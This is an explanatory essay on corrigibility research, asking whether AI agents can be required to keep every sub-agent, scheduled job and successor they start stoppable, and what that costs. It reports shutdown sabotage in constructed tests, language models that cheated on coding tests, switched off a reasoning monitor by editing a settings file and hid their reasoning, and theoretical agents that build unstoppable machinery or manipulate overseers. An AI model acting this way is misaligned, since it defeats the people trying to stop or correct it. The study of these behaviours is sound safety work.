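# Does requiring human control over everything an AI starts rule out useful autonomous work?

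## What it means to require that everything an AI starts stay correctable

In AI safety research, a corrigible AI is one that tolerates, or ideally helps, human attempts to stop, change or correct it. Researchers took up the idea because a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would usually have a reason to resist such attempts, since it would achieve less of that goal if switched off. A further requirement is that anything the system starts while it works must also stay correctable. This matters more now that companies leave AI agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions, to work for long stretches with nobody watching.

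Suppose a company asks an AI agent to keep its accounts reconciled, which means checking that every payment on the bank statement matches an entry in the books. The agent writes a matching program and schedules it to run at 2 a.m. every night. It also starts two sub-agents, which are AI systems that work for it but choose their own actions. One emails customers about missing references, and the other looks into mismatches. The first agent also sends requests to a supplier's service, which issues credit notes. Three weeks later, someone in the finance department notices odd entries and tells the agent to stop.

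After the agent stops, the matching program will still run at two, because the scheduler runs whatever is on its list. The sub-agents may go on emailing customers, and the supplier's computers may be halfway through a credit note. The law professor Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that stopping it cleanly means closing each one in turn. A process that keeps acting after the AI that started it has stopped is called an orphan, and this job could leave several.

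### The demand and the reasons for it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself. The paper restates this last requirement as a rule that an agent may create new agents only "if these new agents are also corrigible".

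Strict inheritance is the strongest form of that rule. An AI may start only processes that people can also correct or stop, and those processes must follow the same limit. Anything that an AI starts, directly or through something else it started, and that can still act, is its descendant. If the rule covered only the agent's direct creations, a stoppable sub-agent could launch an unstoppable program, and the company would have the same problem one step further away.

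Several later works kept the rule. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates it as "corrigible progeny", and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies it to every agent in the line of descent. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives a practical version, in which the original user should probably be able to gracefully shut down every sub-agent that an agent has started. The paper lists how to ensure this as an open question.

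Other researchers leave inheritance out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) does not cover the preservation of safety measures. It discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's two-part version of the problem, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and must not try to cause or prevent the press. On a literal reading, the accounts agent could meet both conditions while leaving its two sub-agents running.

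The argument for including inheritance is that stopping one process gives little safety if another carries on the same work. Soares and colleagues noted that a sufficiently capable system could build new agents without shutdown buttons, as well as disable the shutdown code or manipulate the programmers. The worst case is replacement. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that a corrigible agent is of little value if it hands over to a more capable agent that nobody can correct.

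An agent can create an unstoppable descendant deliberately, but it can also do so by accident, when it does as the company asked and nobody has thought about how the schedule would end. The evidence Perez collects gives some idea of how much weight each possibility deserves. In one set of constructed tests, some models sabotaged their own shutdown in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the misaligned motives the benchmark covered. Perez warns that the dilemmas are stylised and that no real-world base rates exist, and the figures measure resistance to an agent's own shutdown, not to the shutdown of its descendants. Still, for a bookkeeping agent, a forgotten schedule looks likelier than deliberate resistance. It is also much easier to fix, since an agent with no motive to hide a scheduled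 job will not work around a register of such jobs.

### What an agent can leave behind

Descendants differ a great deal in how far they can act on their own. The table puts them in rough order of independence.

| What the agent leaves | In the accounts job | What stopping it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished file | Last month's reconciliation report | Nothing |
| Plain program | The matching program | Ending the process, if it is running |
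| Scheduled job | The two o'clock run | Deleting the entry and ending any run in progress |
| Credential | The key to the company's bank data | Withdrawing the key at the bank |
| Sub-agent | The one that emails customers | Reaching it and whatever it has started |
| Successor | A rewritten version that takes over the job | Reaching the new version, which must still accept the command |
| Outside service | The supplier's credit-note system | The supplier's cooperation |

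A finished file cannot act, so it sits at the bottom of the scale and is not really a descendant. A credential (a password or digital key that opens an account) cannot act either, but it lets any program that holds it act, from any machine, long after the agent has gone. Because such programs depend on the credential, it also gives people a way to stop them. Perez observes that a model's output becomes an action only through the conventional program that runs the model, and people can halt that program by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

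Controlling the keys that sub-agents need is more useful than keeping a list of their names. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes systems that create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so fast that giving each one a lasting credential becomes infeasible, so they need temporary ones. A finance department would struggle to keep a list of such sub-agents current, but it could more easily control the keys they all need.

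Unlike a sub-agent, a successor takes over from its maker. If the accounts agent rewrites its own instructions and the new version no longer responds to the finance department, the department has lost control of the agent, however well the old version behaved.

The rule starts to look restrictive in the bottom row of the table. Taken literally, strict inheritance forbids the call to the supplier unless the finance department could halt the supplier's computers, and suppliers have little reason to give a customer that power. An opaque endpoint is an outside system that can neither be stopped nor show that it has stopped. Much useful office work, such as placing orders and booking travel, depends on systems of roughly this kind.

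### Four settings that fix the price

Nobody can judge the drawbacks of strict inheritance without first settling which descendants it covers, what correction it guarantees, how much delay it allows, and how much anyone may spend to maintain it. The 2015 paper leaves all four questions at least partly open.

Soares and colleagues described what the rule covers as "new subsystems" in one sentence and "new agents" in the next. If only agents count, the rule covers the two sub-agents and any successor but not the nightly schedule. That reading is easy to comply with, but it lets the agent do through a plain program what it may not do through a sub-agent. Soares and colleagues saw the same weakness in penalties for defined kinds of misbehaviour, which give a system a reason to look for conduct just outside the definition. Counting everything closes this loophole but also brings the supplier's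 service under the rule.

Correcting a descendant could mean stopping it, changing it, or undoing what it did. The general definition of 2015 includes altering the system as well as turning it off, while the narrower shutdown problem in the same paper requires only that sub-agents and successors obey shutdown commands. Stopping is the easiest of the three. Changing a running sub-agent requires it to accept new instructions halfway through its work. Undoing can be easy or impossible, depending on where the effect landed. The company can reverse a wrong entry in its own books in a minute, but it needs the supplier's agreement to reverse a credit note and can never unsend an email. Perez notes that even a successful interruption does not undo what the system has already done. A rule that required undoing would therefore exclude far more work than one that required stopping.

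An immediate stop can be more dangerous than a delayed one, as engineers who build stop controls for machines know. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the release its operators hoped to prevent, so they shut it down in a fixed order. Machinery standards distinguish cutting power immediately from making a controlled stop and then removing power. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", though, as Perez complains, it does not specify what a safe state is. How much delay is tolerable depends on what the descendant can do in the meantime. In the accounts job, an instant kill could leave one half of a double entry in the books. Waiting a few seconds for the transaction to finish would be better, and waiting until just before the next run at two might be good enough. For an agent that sells shares faster than its owner can read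 the confirmations, a few seconds might be far too long.

Delay also raises a problem with clean-up. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations when somebody shuts it down. OpenAI suggests that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. That script is itself a descendant and runs after the stop, so a rule that ended every descendant at the instant of the command would end the script too. OpenAI adds that a graceful fallback might sometimes need considerable agency of its own, perhaps from a separate AI agent. So even a strict rule must allow a short, bounded clean-up, and somebody has to be able to stop the clean-up as well.

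The last setting is how much to give up to keep what the agent starts correctable. This includes the programmer's time to build a stop control, the computing time to check that it works, and the value of services the agent must do without. Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but did not answer the question.

The right settings need not be the same for every job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* ties the required shutdown behaviour to stated circumstances for this reason, and OpenAI notes that switching off a faulty agent during a life-threatening emergency might do more harm than good. But if people debate whether strict inheritance is practical without specifying the settings, they may be talking about different rules. For the accounts job, requiring that a person can stop the sub-agents before the next run adds almost no burden,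 while requiring that a person can instantly undo anything any descendant did, including at the supplier's end, rules the job out.

### Stopping and approving

All four parts of the 2015 definition concern a person's power to intervene, which the person may never use. None requires the AI to get permission in advance, so a person can have control without approving each step.

Requiring approval for each entry takes much more of people's time than providing a stop control. Suppose the nightly run posts 400 entries and a clerk needs twenty seconds to approve each one. That takes two hours and thirteen minutes every night, and if the clerk is asleep, the work waits until morning. A stop control takes some programming, an occasional test, and a few seconds when somebody needs it. Approval also tends to get less careful as the number of decisions grows. OpenAI warns in its white paper that a user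 with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly, with less chance to consider it, and that approval could become a "rubber stamp".

Prior approval and a stop control can't replace each other. Narrow permissions and approval before consequential actions are preventive, as Perez notes, and they don't stop anything already running. Approving the nightly schedule on Monday doesn't give the clerk a way to end it on Thursday. A stop control, in turn, can't undo a large payment that went out before anyone looked, so a company may well want to require approval for a few actions of that kind and have a stop control for everything.

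One arrangement in between is a ledger of the agent's actions that the user can inspect afterwards. OpenAI proposes this as a lighter method than approval because it hardly slows the agent down. The white paper sensibly adds that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. Another arrangement is a time-out, where the agent pauses at intervals, such as every day or week, until a person has reviewed and reauthorised it. How much this slows the work depends almost entirely on the interval.

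The power to stop an AI places little burden on people, partly because nobody has to act, but this also means that a needed stop may never happen. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained, no stop occurred. Many of those incidents involved deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a finance department would miss a misbehaving agent. One of his narrower findings is more relevant to inheritance. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly in technical capacity for agentic systems and in legal authority for informational and economic harms. Strict inheritance would require that technical capacity, but it would not ensure that anyone notices when a stop is needed.

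### The worry and the reply

People want autonomous agents for work that runs in the background, overnight, and through several helpers and other companies' systems. The commercial worry about strict inheritance is that forbidding an AI to start anything people can't stop would rule out much of this work, so developers would drop the rule, and any who kept it would lose customers to those who didn't. In 2023, OpenAI described similar pressures on vetting and monitoring. Firms may adopt unreliable agents because they think their rivals have, and sellers may cut monitoring to undercut each other on price.

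Supporters of the rule reply that most background and delegated work is ordinary software, which is easy to stop. Schedulers let people delete entries, banks can withdraw keys, and a program that starts sub-agents can keep track of them and pass on a stop command. On this view, the rule requires modest engineering for most of the cases in the table, and developers who call it impractical have usually assumed that it requires people to approve every step, actions to be reversible, or stops to take effect instantly.

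The worry and the reply are both claims about how much developers must give up to keep control, so actual cases can support or undermine them. The worry gains support when developers give up useful speed or whole kinds of work to keep descendants stoppable, or ship a product without the control because it is too expensive. The reply gains support when working systems already have stop controls that sacrifice little and work when tested. It is quite possible that the reply is right about schedules and sub-agents and the worry is right about the supplier.

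## Building-site software: the 2015 example and the cost question it left open

The oldest case is a thought experiment by Soares and colleagues, in which an AI agent at the start of a construction project will write the software that drives all the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button, or leave that feature out and save a little time and computing power. The researchers proved that an agent with the goal they were studying would leave it out, however small the saving and however bad the consequences of machines that nobody could stop.

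### Five requirements for one goal

The agents in the paper choose whatever action has the highest expected score under a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The programmers have written such a rule for the job itself. They know it may contain mistakes, so they want a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers also have a second rule, which scores how well the agent shuts down. The task is to combine the normal goal and the shutdown goal into a single goal that meets five requirements:

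1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the normal goal.

The fourth requirement is strict inheritance, with shutdown as the only form of correction.

The agent could use the normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button and the shutdown goal if somebody does, but this fails unless the two scores match. Suppose finishing the building is worth 100, shutting down on request is worth 40, and the agent expects a 10% chance that someone will press the button. Honest work is then worth 94 on average. If lying to the site manager would reduce progress by one point but remove any chance of a press, lying is worth 99, so the agent lies. Raising the shutdown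 reward to 200 gives the agent the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to shut it down.

### Making the agent indifferent

A shutdown reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the prospects of the job changed. If cheap steel made the project worth 130, the agent would have a reason to avoid the button again. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference to keep the two sides level. In the version that the paper analyses, the agent adds a correction to its shutdown score, and works out that correction separately for each action it considers:

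*correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody presses*

The first term adds the full score the agent would have expected had the work continued, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. The second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down, so the agent gains nothing by seeking a press. Adding this correction to the shutdown score cancels the shutdown score and leaves only the expected normal score, so the agent expects the same total whether or not anybody presses.

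The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button. Its earlier actions have already fixed the size of the correction, so it can raise its score only by doing well on the shutdown goal. Before the press, it behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is certain that nobody will press the button. So the design meets the first requirement and, on a natural reading, the fifth.

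### Why the agent leaves the stop control out

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button gains nothing from machines that respond to it. Suppose stoppable software scores 100 on the normal goal, unstoppable software scores 100.1 because it takes slightly less work, and being unable to stop the machines lowers the score on the shutdown goal by 1,000 points.

| | Stoppable machines | Unstoppable machines |
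|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses | 100 | 100.1 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 100 | 1,100.1 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 100 | 100.1 |

The unstoppable design wins by 0.1 whether or not anybody presses, so the likelihood of a press makes no difference, and neither does the size of the loss. If the loss were a million points, the correction would grow to 1,000,100.1 and the total would still be 100.1. By Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper, if one action beats another by any amount on the normal goal, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is on the shutdown goal. The correction in effect offsets what the agent loses by destroying its own ability to stop, because the total always equals the expected normal score and the shutdown score never enters the comparison.

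Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, but Soares and colleagues noted that it still leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

The theorem does not support the commercial worry about inheritance, because it does not address whether stoppable machines are expensive. The agent in the example would refuse any cost, however small, because its goal puts no value on being able to stop the machines. A building firm could refuse to install crane software without a stop control, and the agent would then have to choose among stoppable designs. The theorem matters most where an agent is free to pick the design and nobody inspects the result, as in much unattended work.

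The same false certainty can lead the agent to build things it shouldn't. In another of the paper's examples, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, and because the agent counts only the unpressed cases, it expects 10. So it builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. A site agent with this goal might rig its own button to go off whenever a delivery was late. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this fault, but the failure to pass on shutdown behaviour seemed harder to fix.

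### How much an agent should pay

The fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that cares only about the normal goal until somebody presses the button will take the extra 0.1, while one that keeps the machines stoppable gives it up and falls slightly short on that goal. Both requirements can hold only if "otherwise pursue the normal goal" lets the agent give up some of that goal to preserve control. Soares and colleagues left open how much it may give up.

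The paper's seventh footnote rules out one answer, which is to tell an agent to pass on shutdown behaviour "at all costs". Such an agent might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. Suppose an agent counts the 1,000-point loss directly, with no correction, and expects someone to press the shutdown button. A test that cuts the chance of a failed stop from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth 0.9 points to the agent, so it will run the test if doing so uses less than 0.9 points' worth of resources. If the loss were a million points, the same test would be worth 900 points, nine times the value of the building, and a second test that cut the chance to 0.001% would be worth another 90. If the loss were infinite, the agent would never have a reason to stop testing. Somebody therefore has to set a finite penalty for failure, and that penalty limits what the agent will spend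 on preventing it.

Later designs use different methods to set how much an agent will give up to keep software stoppable. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analysed a 2016 proposal called causal indifference. The agent scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one where somebody gives the stop instruction and one where nobody does, and adds the scores. It can't change how much each world counts. With the numbers above, the stoppable software scores 100 and the unstoppable software −899.9, so the agent gives up the 0.1 and chooses the stoppable software. Carey and Everitt found that such agents avoid creating sub-agents that nobody can correct, although in one of their examples the agent still manipulates the person who might ask it to stop. Their proof also needs a penalty for failing to stop that outweighs any gain from disobedience, so whoever sets that penalty still has to answer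 the question the 2015 example left open.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks the agent's aims in strict order, putting deference to people and their access to the off-switch ahead of the task, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss of control. The footnote's objection seems to apply to this design, since the smallest improvement in control would outrank the whole building unless something else in the design limited the checking. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method loses no performance as long as nobody requests a change.

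*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues, more optimistically, that a capable agent will usually want sub-agents it can stop and redirect, because this helps it achieve its own goals. It will therefore include control features without being told to, despite the extra resources they require. But in one of the paper's examples, a factory's shutdown goal penalises only fully assembled petrol cars. A sub-agent that makes only petrol engines incurs no penalty, so that goal gives the agent no incentive to build in a stop function. The paper relies on the general incentive in such cases. This seems thin support for expecting sub-agents to inherit human control, because the incentive is for the agent to keep control of its sub-agents, and people benefit only if the agent uses that control when they tell it to stop.

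### What it means to stop a building site

Theorem 6 assumes that someone has already written a goal that scores shutdown correctly, and Soares and colleagues doubted that this would be easy. A program that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world can save its state to disk and switch off the power. An agent partway through constructing a building has no equally simple way to stop. If it lets go of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If shutting down requires it to demolish what it has started, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials first, it might follow the instruction literally in a way nobody intended.

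A moving crane also needs time to stop. Perez gives the example of a train, whose stopping time no rule can shorten because its braking distance depends on physics. The same must be true of a crane with a swinging load.

Carey and Everitt asked when a stop would be safe for the person who orders it. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to request a stop, and the agent responds. The model separately records whether the system has shut down, and it counts as shut down only if all its sub-agents have shut down too. The model therefore covers an agent that obeys the request but can't carry it out because of something it started earlier, as when the building-site agent halts but its cranes keep moving.

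Carey and Everitt set three conditions. Obedience means that the whole system shuts down whenever the person requests it. Vigilance means that the person requests shutdown whenever stopping would be better than continuing, judging by the information they have. The agent has to ensure this, so it can't hide or distort what the person needs to know. Caution means that stopping must not leave the person worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

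Together, the conditions guarantee that a person who uses the agent ends up, on average, at or above that neutral level. If stopping would be better than continuing, a vigilant person tells the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. If continuing would be at least as good, the person loses nothing by letting it run. The person therefore does at least as well as if they had stopped the agent every time, and caution ensures that stopping it every time would have been acceptable.

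The caution condition applies to the half-built building. Without it, an agent could avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable. For example, it might hold up a wall with jacks that only it could operate, so a well-informed site manager would not press the stop button. A cautious agent would prop up the wall before moving on. Stopping it would then do much less damage, but the ordinary work would need more temporary supports and would probably go more slowly.

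Supervising work that runs unattended is likely to take more effort. Carey and Everitt concede that their conditions require constant supervision, which may be impractical. A person could meet the condition by stopping the system at every doubt, but that would waste a lot of work. People can avoid some unnecessary stops if they know more about what the agent will do next. If the site agent published tomorrow's crane movements every evening, the manager could object to one lift and let the rest go ahead. At two in the morning, however, nobody in the finance department is supervising unless an alert wakes them.

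Carey and Everitt also proposed an algorithm that finds the plan that does the job best while meeting all three conditions. But obedience and vigilance must hold with certainty, and no real crane has brakes that are certain to work. They acknowledge that requiring certainty is strict in the case of vigilance, and leave it to future work to find out when existing methods come close enough. A deeper difficulty is that vigilance and caution depend on what the person really values, and anyone who could write that down in full would have much less need of a stop button.

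### How later work narrowed the problem

Much of the later research has concentrated on shutting down the agent itself. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem keeps four of the five 2015 requirements and omits the one about sub-agents and successors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses much the same version. Each act in its model includes a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent shuts down, but there is no obvious place to record that a crane keeps running afterwards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* narrows the question further, to cases where the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. It drops the ban on causing a shutdown request and does not discuss sub-agents.

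There are good reasons to start with the agent's own button. According to Perez's summary of Thornley's theorems, some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button. Carey and Everitt also consider only a single stop instruction, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

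But the cost of solving the narrower problem may not tell us much about the cost of inheritance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticises the "safety tax", or loss of performance, that comes from training agents to be neutral about how long they run. In its example, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. Ordinary training often produces an agent that presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent trained for neutrality randomises between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more extra coins. All of this loss comes from the agent's neutrality about its own running time, so fitting a crane with a stop control could still be cheap.

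The narrower versions omit sub-agents, and whether that matters depends on why an agent leaves something unstoppable behind. Thornley's version covers deliberate evasion, because it counts making copies that ignore the button and recruiting other agents to block it as ways of preventing shutdown. But the agent that writes the crane software need not be evading anything. It leaves out the stop control to save 0.1, does nothing to its own button, and shuts down promptly when somebody presses it. Like the accounts agent that stops but leaves its sub-agents running, it breaks none of Thornley's conditions. It would fail Carey and Everitt's test of obedience if the crane software counts as a sub-agent.

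## A goal design said to pass on correctability without loss of performance

The August 2026 revision of *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, shows how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one and extends the method to everything the agent creates, including sub-agents and successors. Hudson claims that neither version loses any performance as long as nobody requests a change. If the claim held for descendants as it does for the agent itself, developers would have little commercial reason to resist strict inheritance, but the proof for descendants leaves out the cost that developers would care about most.

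### A free way to refuse

In Hudson's main example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target square. On the way, it has to pass a square that may trigger a request to shut down. A button away from the direct route disables such requests. The agent should go straight to the target and shut down if a request arrives, but ordinary rewards don't produce this behaviour. An agent rewarded only for reaching the target goes straight there and refuses to shut down. If its programmers remove its ability to refuse, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to keep stepping back onto the square that triggers requests until one arrives.

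Hudson starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse. With each move, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any request that arrives during that move, and refusing costs nothing, so a detour to the button becomes a waste of time. Hudson then scores each move by the long-run reward the agent would expect if it refused, even when it accepts. The last step is a small bonus for accepting:

*score = expected long-run reward if the agent refuses + bonus if it accepts*

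In the experiments, the target is worth 32 points, the reward shrinks by 5% each step, the square triggers a request 90% of the time, and the bonus is 8. Suppose the direct route leaves about 19 of the 32 points and the detour leaves about 16.

| Route and choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 19 | 19 |
| Direct, accept | 1.9 | 27 |
| Button first, refuse | 16 | 16 |
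| Button first, accept | 16 | 24 |

Going straight and refusing scores highest under the original goal, while going straight and accepting scores highest under the transformed goal. A smaller bonus would give the same result, because it adds the same amount to both routes. The agent gains nothing by provoking a request, since it earns the bonus for choosing to accept, whether or not a request arrives. It considers only the score of its next move, which already includes a prediction of the long-run reward, so it has no reason to stay in operation to collect more. Hudson notes that if pressing the button didn't lower the agent's score, the agent would have no reason not to press it, so designers must ensure that disabling the request channel lowers the score at least slightly.

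For this basic version, the claim of no lost performance seems sound. In Theorem 3.1, Hudson compares an agent that has the original goal with one that has the transformed goal, and scores both on the original goal until the first request arrives. Both agents act the same way, so they earn the same reward. The theorem assumes that the original goal gives no reward for the agent keeping that goal, and that the world responds to the agent's actions regardless of its goal. Hudson expects a small gain in some cases, because the agent no longer puts effort into avoiding correction.

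Hudson also trained small neural networks on a grid with two shutdown squares, one for authorised requests and one for unauthorised ones, each with its own disabling button. In the two set-ups where an authorised request could arrive, networks with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as requests came. No other training method reached 10%. Networks that couldn't refuse pressed the disabling button for authorised requests in 63% and 80% of runs, much as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, where a request would change which fruit the agent picked, agents with the transformed goal accepted the change in 95% to 98% of trials, compared with about 5% for agents trained the ordinary way.

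### Adding a penalty for uncorrectable descendants

To cover descendants, Hudson assumes designers already know which actions create an agent that people can't correct, or one that may create such agents. The method then makes two changes.

The agent can now refuse requests on behalf of its descendants as well as itself, which removes one reason to avoid stoppable sub-agents. Suppose a stoppable sub-agent would earn 100 points if people left it alone and 20 if they stopped it early, and both outcomes are equally likely. An ordinary agent values it at 60 and would rather start an unstoppable sub-agent worth 90. An agent that scores its choices as if it refused every request values the stoppable one at 100 and chooses it.

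The other change is to penalise every action in the known set. Hudson makes the penalty larger than the gap between the highest and lowest expected rewards, so that no action in the set can score higher than one outside it. The original three steps then make this penalised goal corrigible. According to Theorem 3.6, the resulting goal passes on corrigibility from one generation of agents to the next, and Hudson says it loses no performance when nobody requests a change.

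### The cost that Theorem 3.6 leaves out

Suppose an agent can do a job with an unstoppable program worth 100 points or a stoppable one worth 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Here the stoppable program is worth less only because it is slower. A penalty of 101 is large enough, and the bonus for accepting requests can be 1.

| The agent's goal | Unstoppable program | Stoppable program | Nothing | Reward it earns on the job |
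|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Penalised | −1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Penalised and transformed | 0 | 61 | 1 | 60 |

The agents in the last two rows both earn 60, which is the equality Hudson proves. The agent with the original goal earns 100. The theorem doesn't count this 40-point loss because its baseline is an agent that already has the penalty.

The proof in the appendix supports this reading. Hudson shows there that the final agent takes the same actions as an agent with the penalised goal, and therefore earns the same reward. The theorem's notation is less clear, because it gives the comparison agent the original goal but scores it on the penalised one. Read literally, the theorem fails in the example, where an agent with the original goal would choose the unstoppable program and score −1 on the penalised goal, while the final agent would score 60. The equality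 requires the comparison agent to have the penalised goal from the start, as it does in the proof.

The loss that the theorem omits is easy to write down:

*cost of inheritance = best expected reward from any action − best expected reward from a permitted action*

Requiring an AI to choose stoppable options causes no loss of performance whenever one of them is as good as the best unstoppable option. In the accounts job, the matching program runs equally well from a schedule that the finance department can edit, so a rule against uneditable schedules does not reduce performance. But if the only permitted alternative to the supplier's credit-note service is for a clerk to telephone the supplier and wait a day, the company loses the value of that day and the clerk's time.

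In fairness to Hudson, any agent that obeys strict inheritance has to give up the unstoppable program, and the theorem establishes that the method adds no further loss. That helps anyone who has already decided to impose the rule, but not a developer who is still deciding whether the loss from the rule itself is acceptable.

The penalty is also an extreme answer to a question Soares and colleagues left open in 2015, which is how much an agent should give up to preserve control. The agent would take a stoppable option worth 1 over an unstoppable one worth 100. It would not fall into the endless checking they warned about, because whoever draws up the set of forbidden actions has to do the checking in advance. That person must decide whether, say, a 0.1% chance that a sub-agent ignores a stop command is enough to forbid starting it. If any chance of failure were enough, the agent could start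 almost nothing.

### Which actions create an agent

Hudson leaves a full definition of "creating an agent" to others but suggests, as a short-term approximation, counting actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible.

In the accounts job, this test would flag nothing the agent starts. The agent creates its two sub-agents by giving instructions to a model that somebody else has already trained, writes the matching program in ordinary code, and sends the supplier's service a request. The test would also miss a successor that the agent made by rewriting its own instructions. It might also forbid harmless things, such as a small network that sorts invoices by type. That network never acts on its own, but nobody would normally train it on a goal that provides for accepting updates.

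A broader definition must specify how far an agent's responsibility extends. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman treats everything outside the agent as a physical process that it may influence, with no built-in distinction between a machine it controls and a person it sends messages to. Holtman imagines a factory agent that founds and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. If somebody tells the agent to stop making petrol cars, it will probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from founding another with their own money.

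Holtman suggests using property rights as a boundary, so that stopping would mean bringing to rest the parts of the world that the agent owns. This is sensible for the club, but it would exempt the supplier's service and any program the agent managed to start on somebody else's computer, where an unstoppable program would do the most harm.

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University uses a more concrete definition in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has a "spawn" command, which starts a new process from source code, a trained model or a prompt. That covers both sub-agents and the matching program. But Nayebi's examples of other commands include "write", and an agent might start a program without "spawn" by writing a line into a scheduler's list. A definition in terms of commands therefore seems to work only if the developer has blocked the other ways to start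 a process.

### Experiments without descendants

Hudson's third experiment gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. The prompt included an instruction to cheat and a warning that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and block the code if it detected an intention to cheat. In some versions, the model could switch the monitor off by writing one line to a settings file. The figures are averages over the three models.

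| | Ordinary goal | Ordinary goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal, monitor can be disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by cheating | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

With the ordinary goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor on every problem, while GPT-OSS-120B did so on only 33%, partly because it often refused the task. Kimi-K2.5 accounted for most of the hidden reasoning. Hiding it made little difference, since the monitor caught nearly all the cheating in every version.

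These results are weaker evidence than the drop from 73% to 1% suggests. Hudson expressed the transformed goal by telling the models to "act as though you will disable the monitor" but not to disable it. A model that simply follows the second half of that instruction leaves the monitor on, even if it understands nothing else. Only the ordinary prompt told the models not to get caught, which probably explains some of the fall in hidden reasoning. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect than prompting, but has not yet tried it on language models.

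None of the three experiments includes a descendant. The grid agents cannot start anything, and the language models write one program and perhaps one settings file. A test of inheritance would let an agent choose between a stoppable helper and a faster unstoppable one, and vary the difference in speed. This would test both the penalty and the definition of creating an agent. Nobody can infer the result from how an agent responds to its own shutdown.

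### Two sub-agents at the same price

Holtman simulated a choice of roughly this kind in 2019. A factory agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes ten petrol cars at each step. One version of the sub-agent obeys a stop signal and the other ignores it.

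An agent with no corrigibility measures built the stoppable line, because it expected the button press and would then lose 20 points a step with an unstoppable line. When Holtman added a correction that made the agent indifferent to the press, it also became indifferent to which line it built, for much the same reason as in the 2015 example. Holtman restored the preference for the stoppable line by adding a 10,000-point penalty for any situation in which the agent could no longer achieve a minimum score after the press. Another agent, with the correction at 90% strength, also built the stoppable line, but it began using some of the factory's capacity to lobby for a later press.

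The two sub-agents cost the same to build, so the simulation doesn't test whether the agent would pay extra for the stoppable one. It does show how delay can cause waste. The corrected agents sent the stop signal only after the button press, and the signal took one step to arrive, so the second line made ten more petrol cars that nobody wanted.

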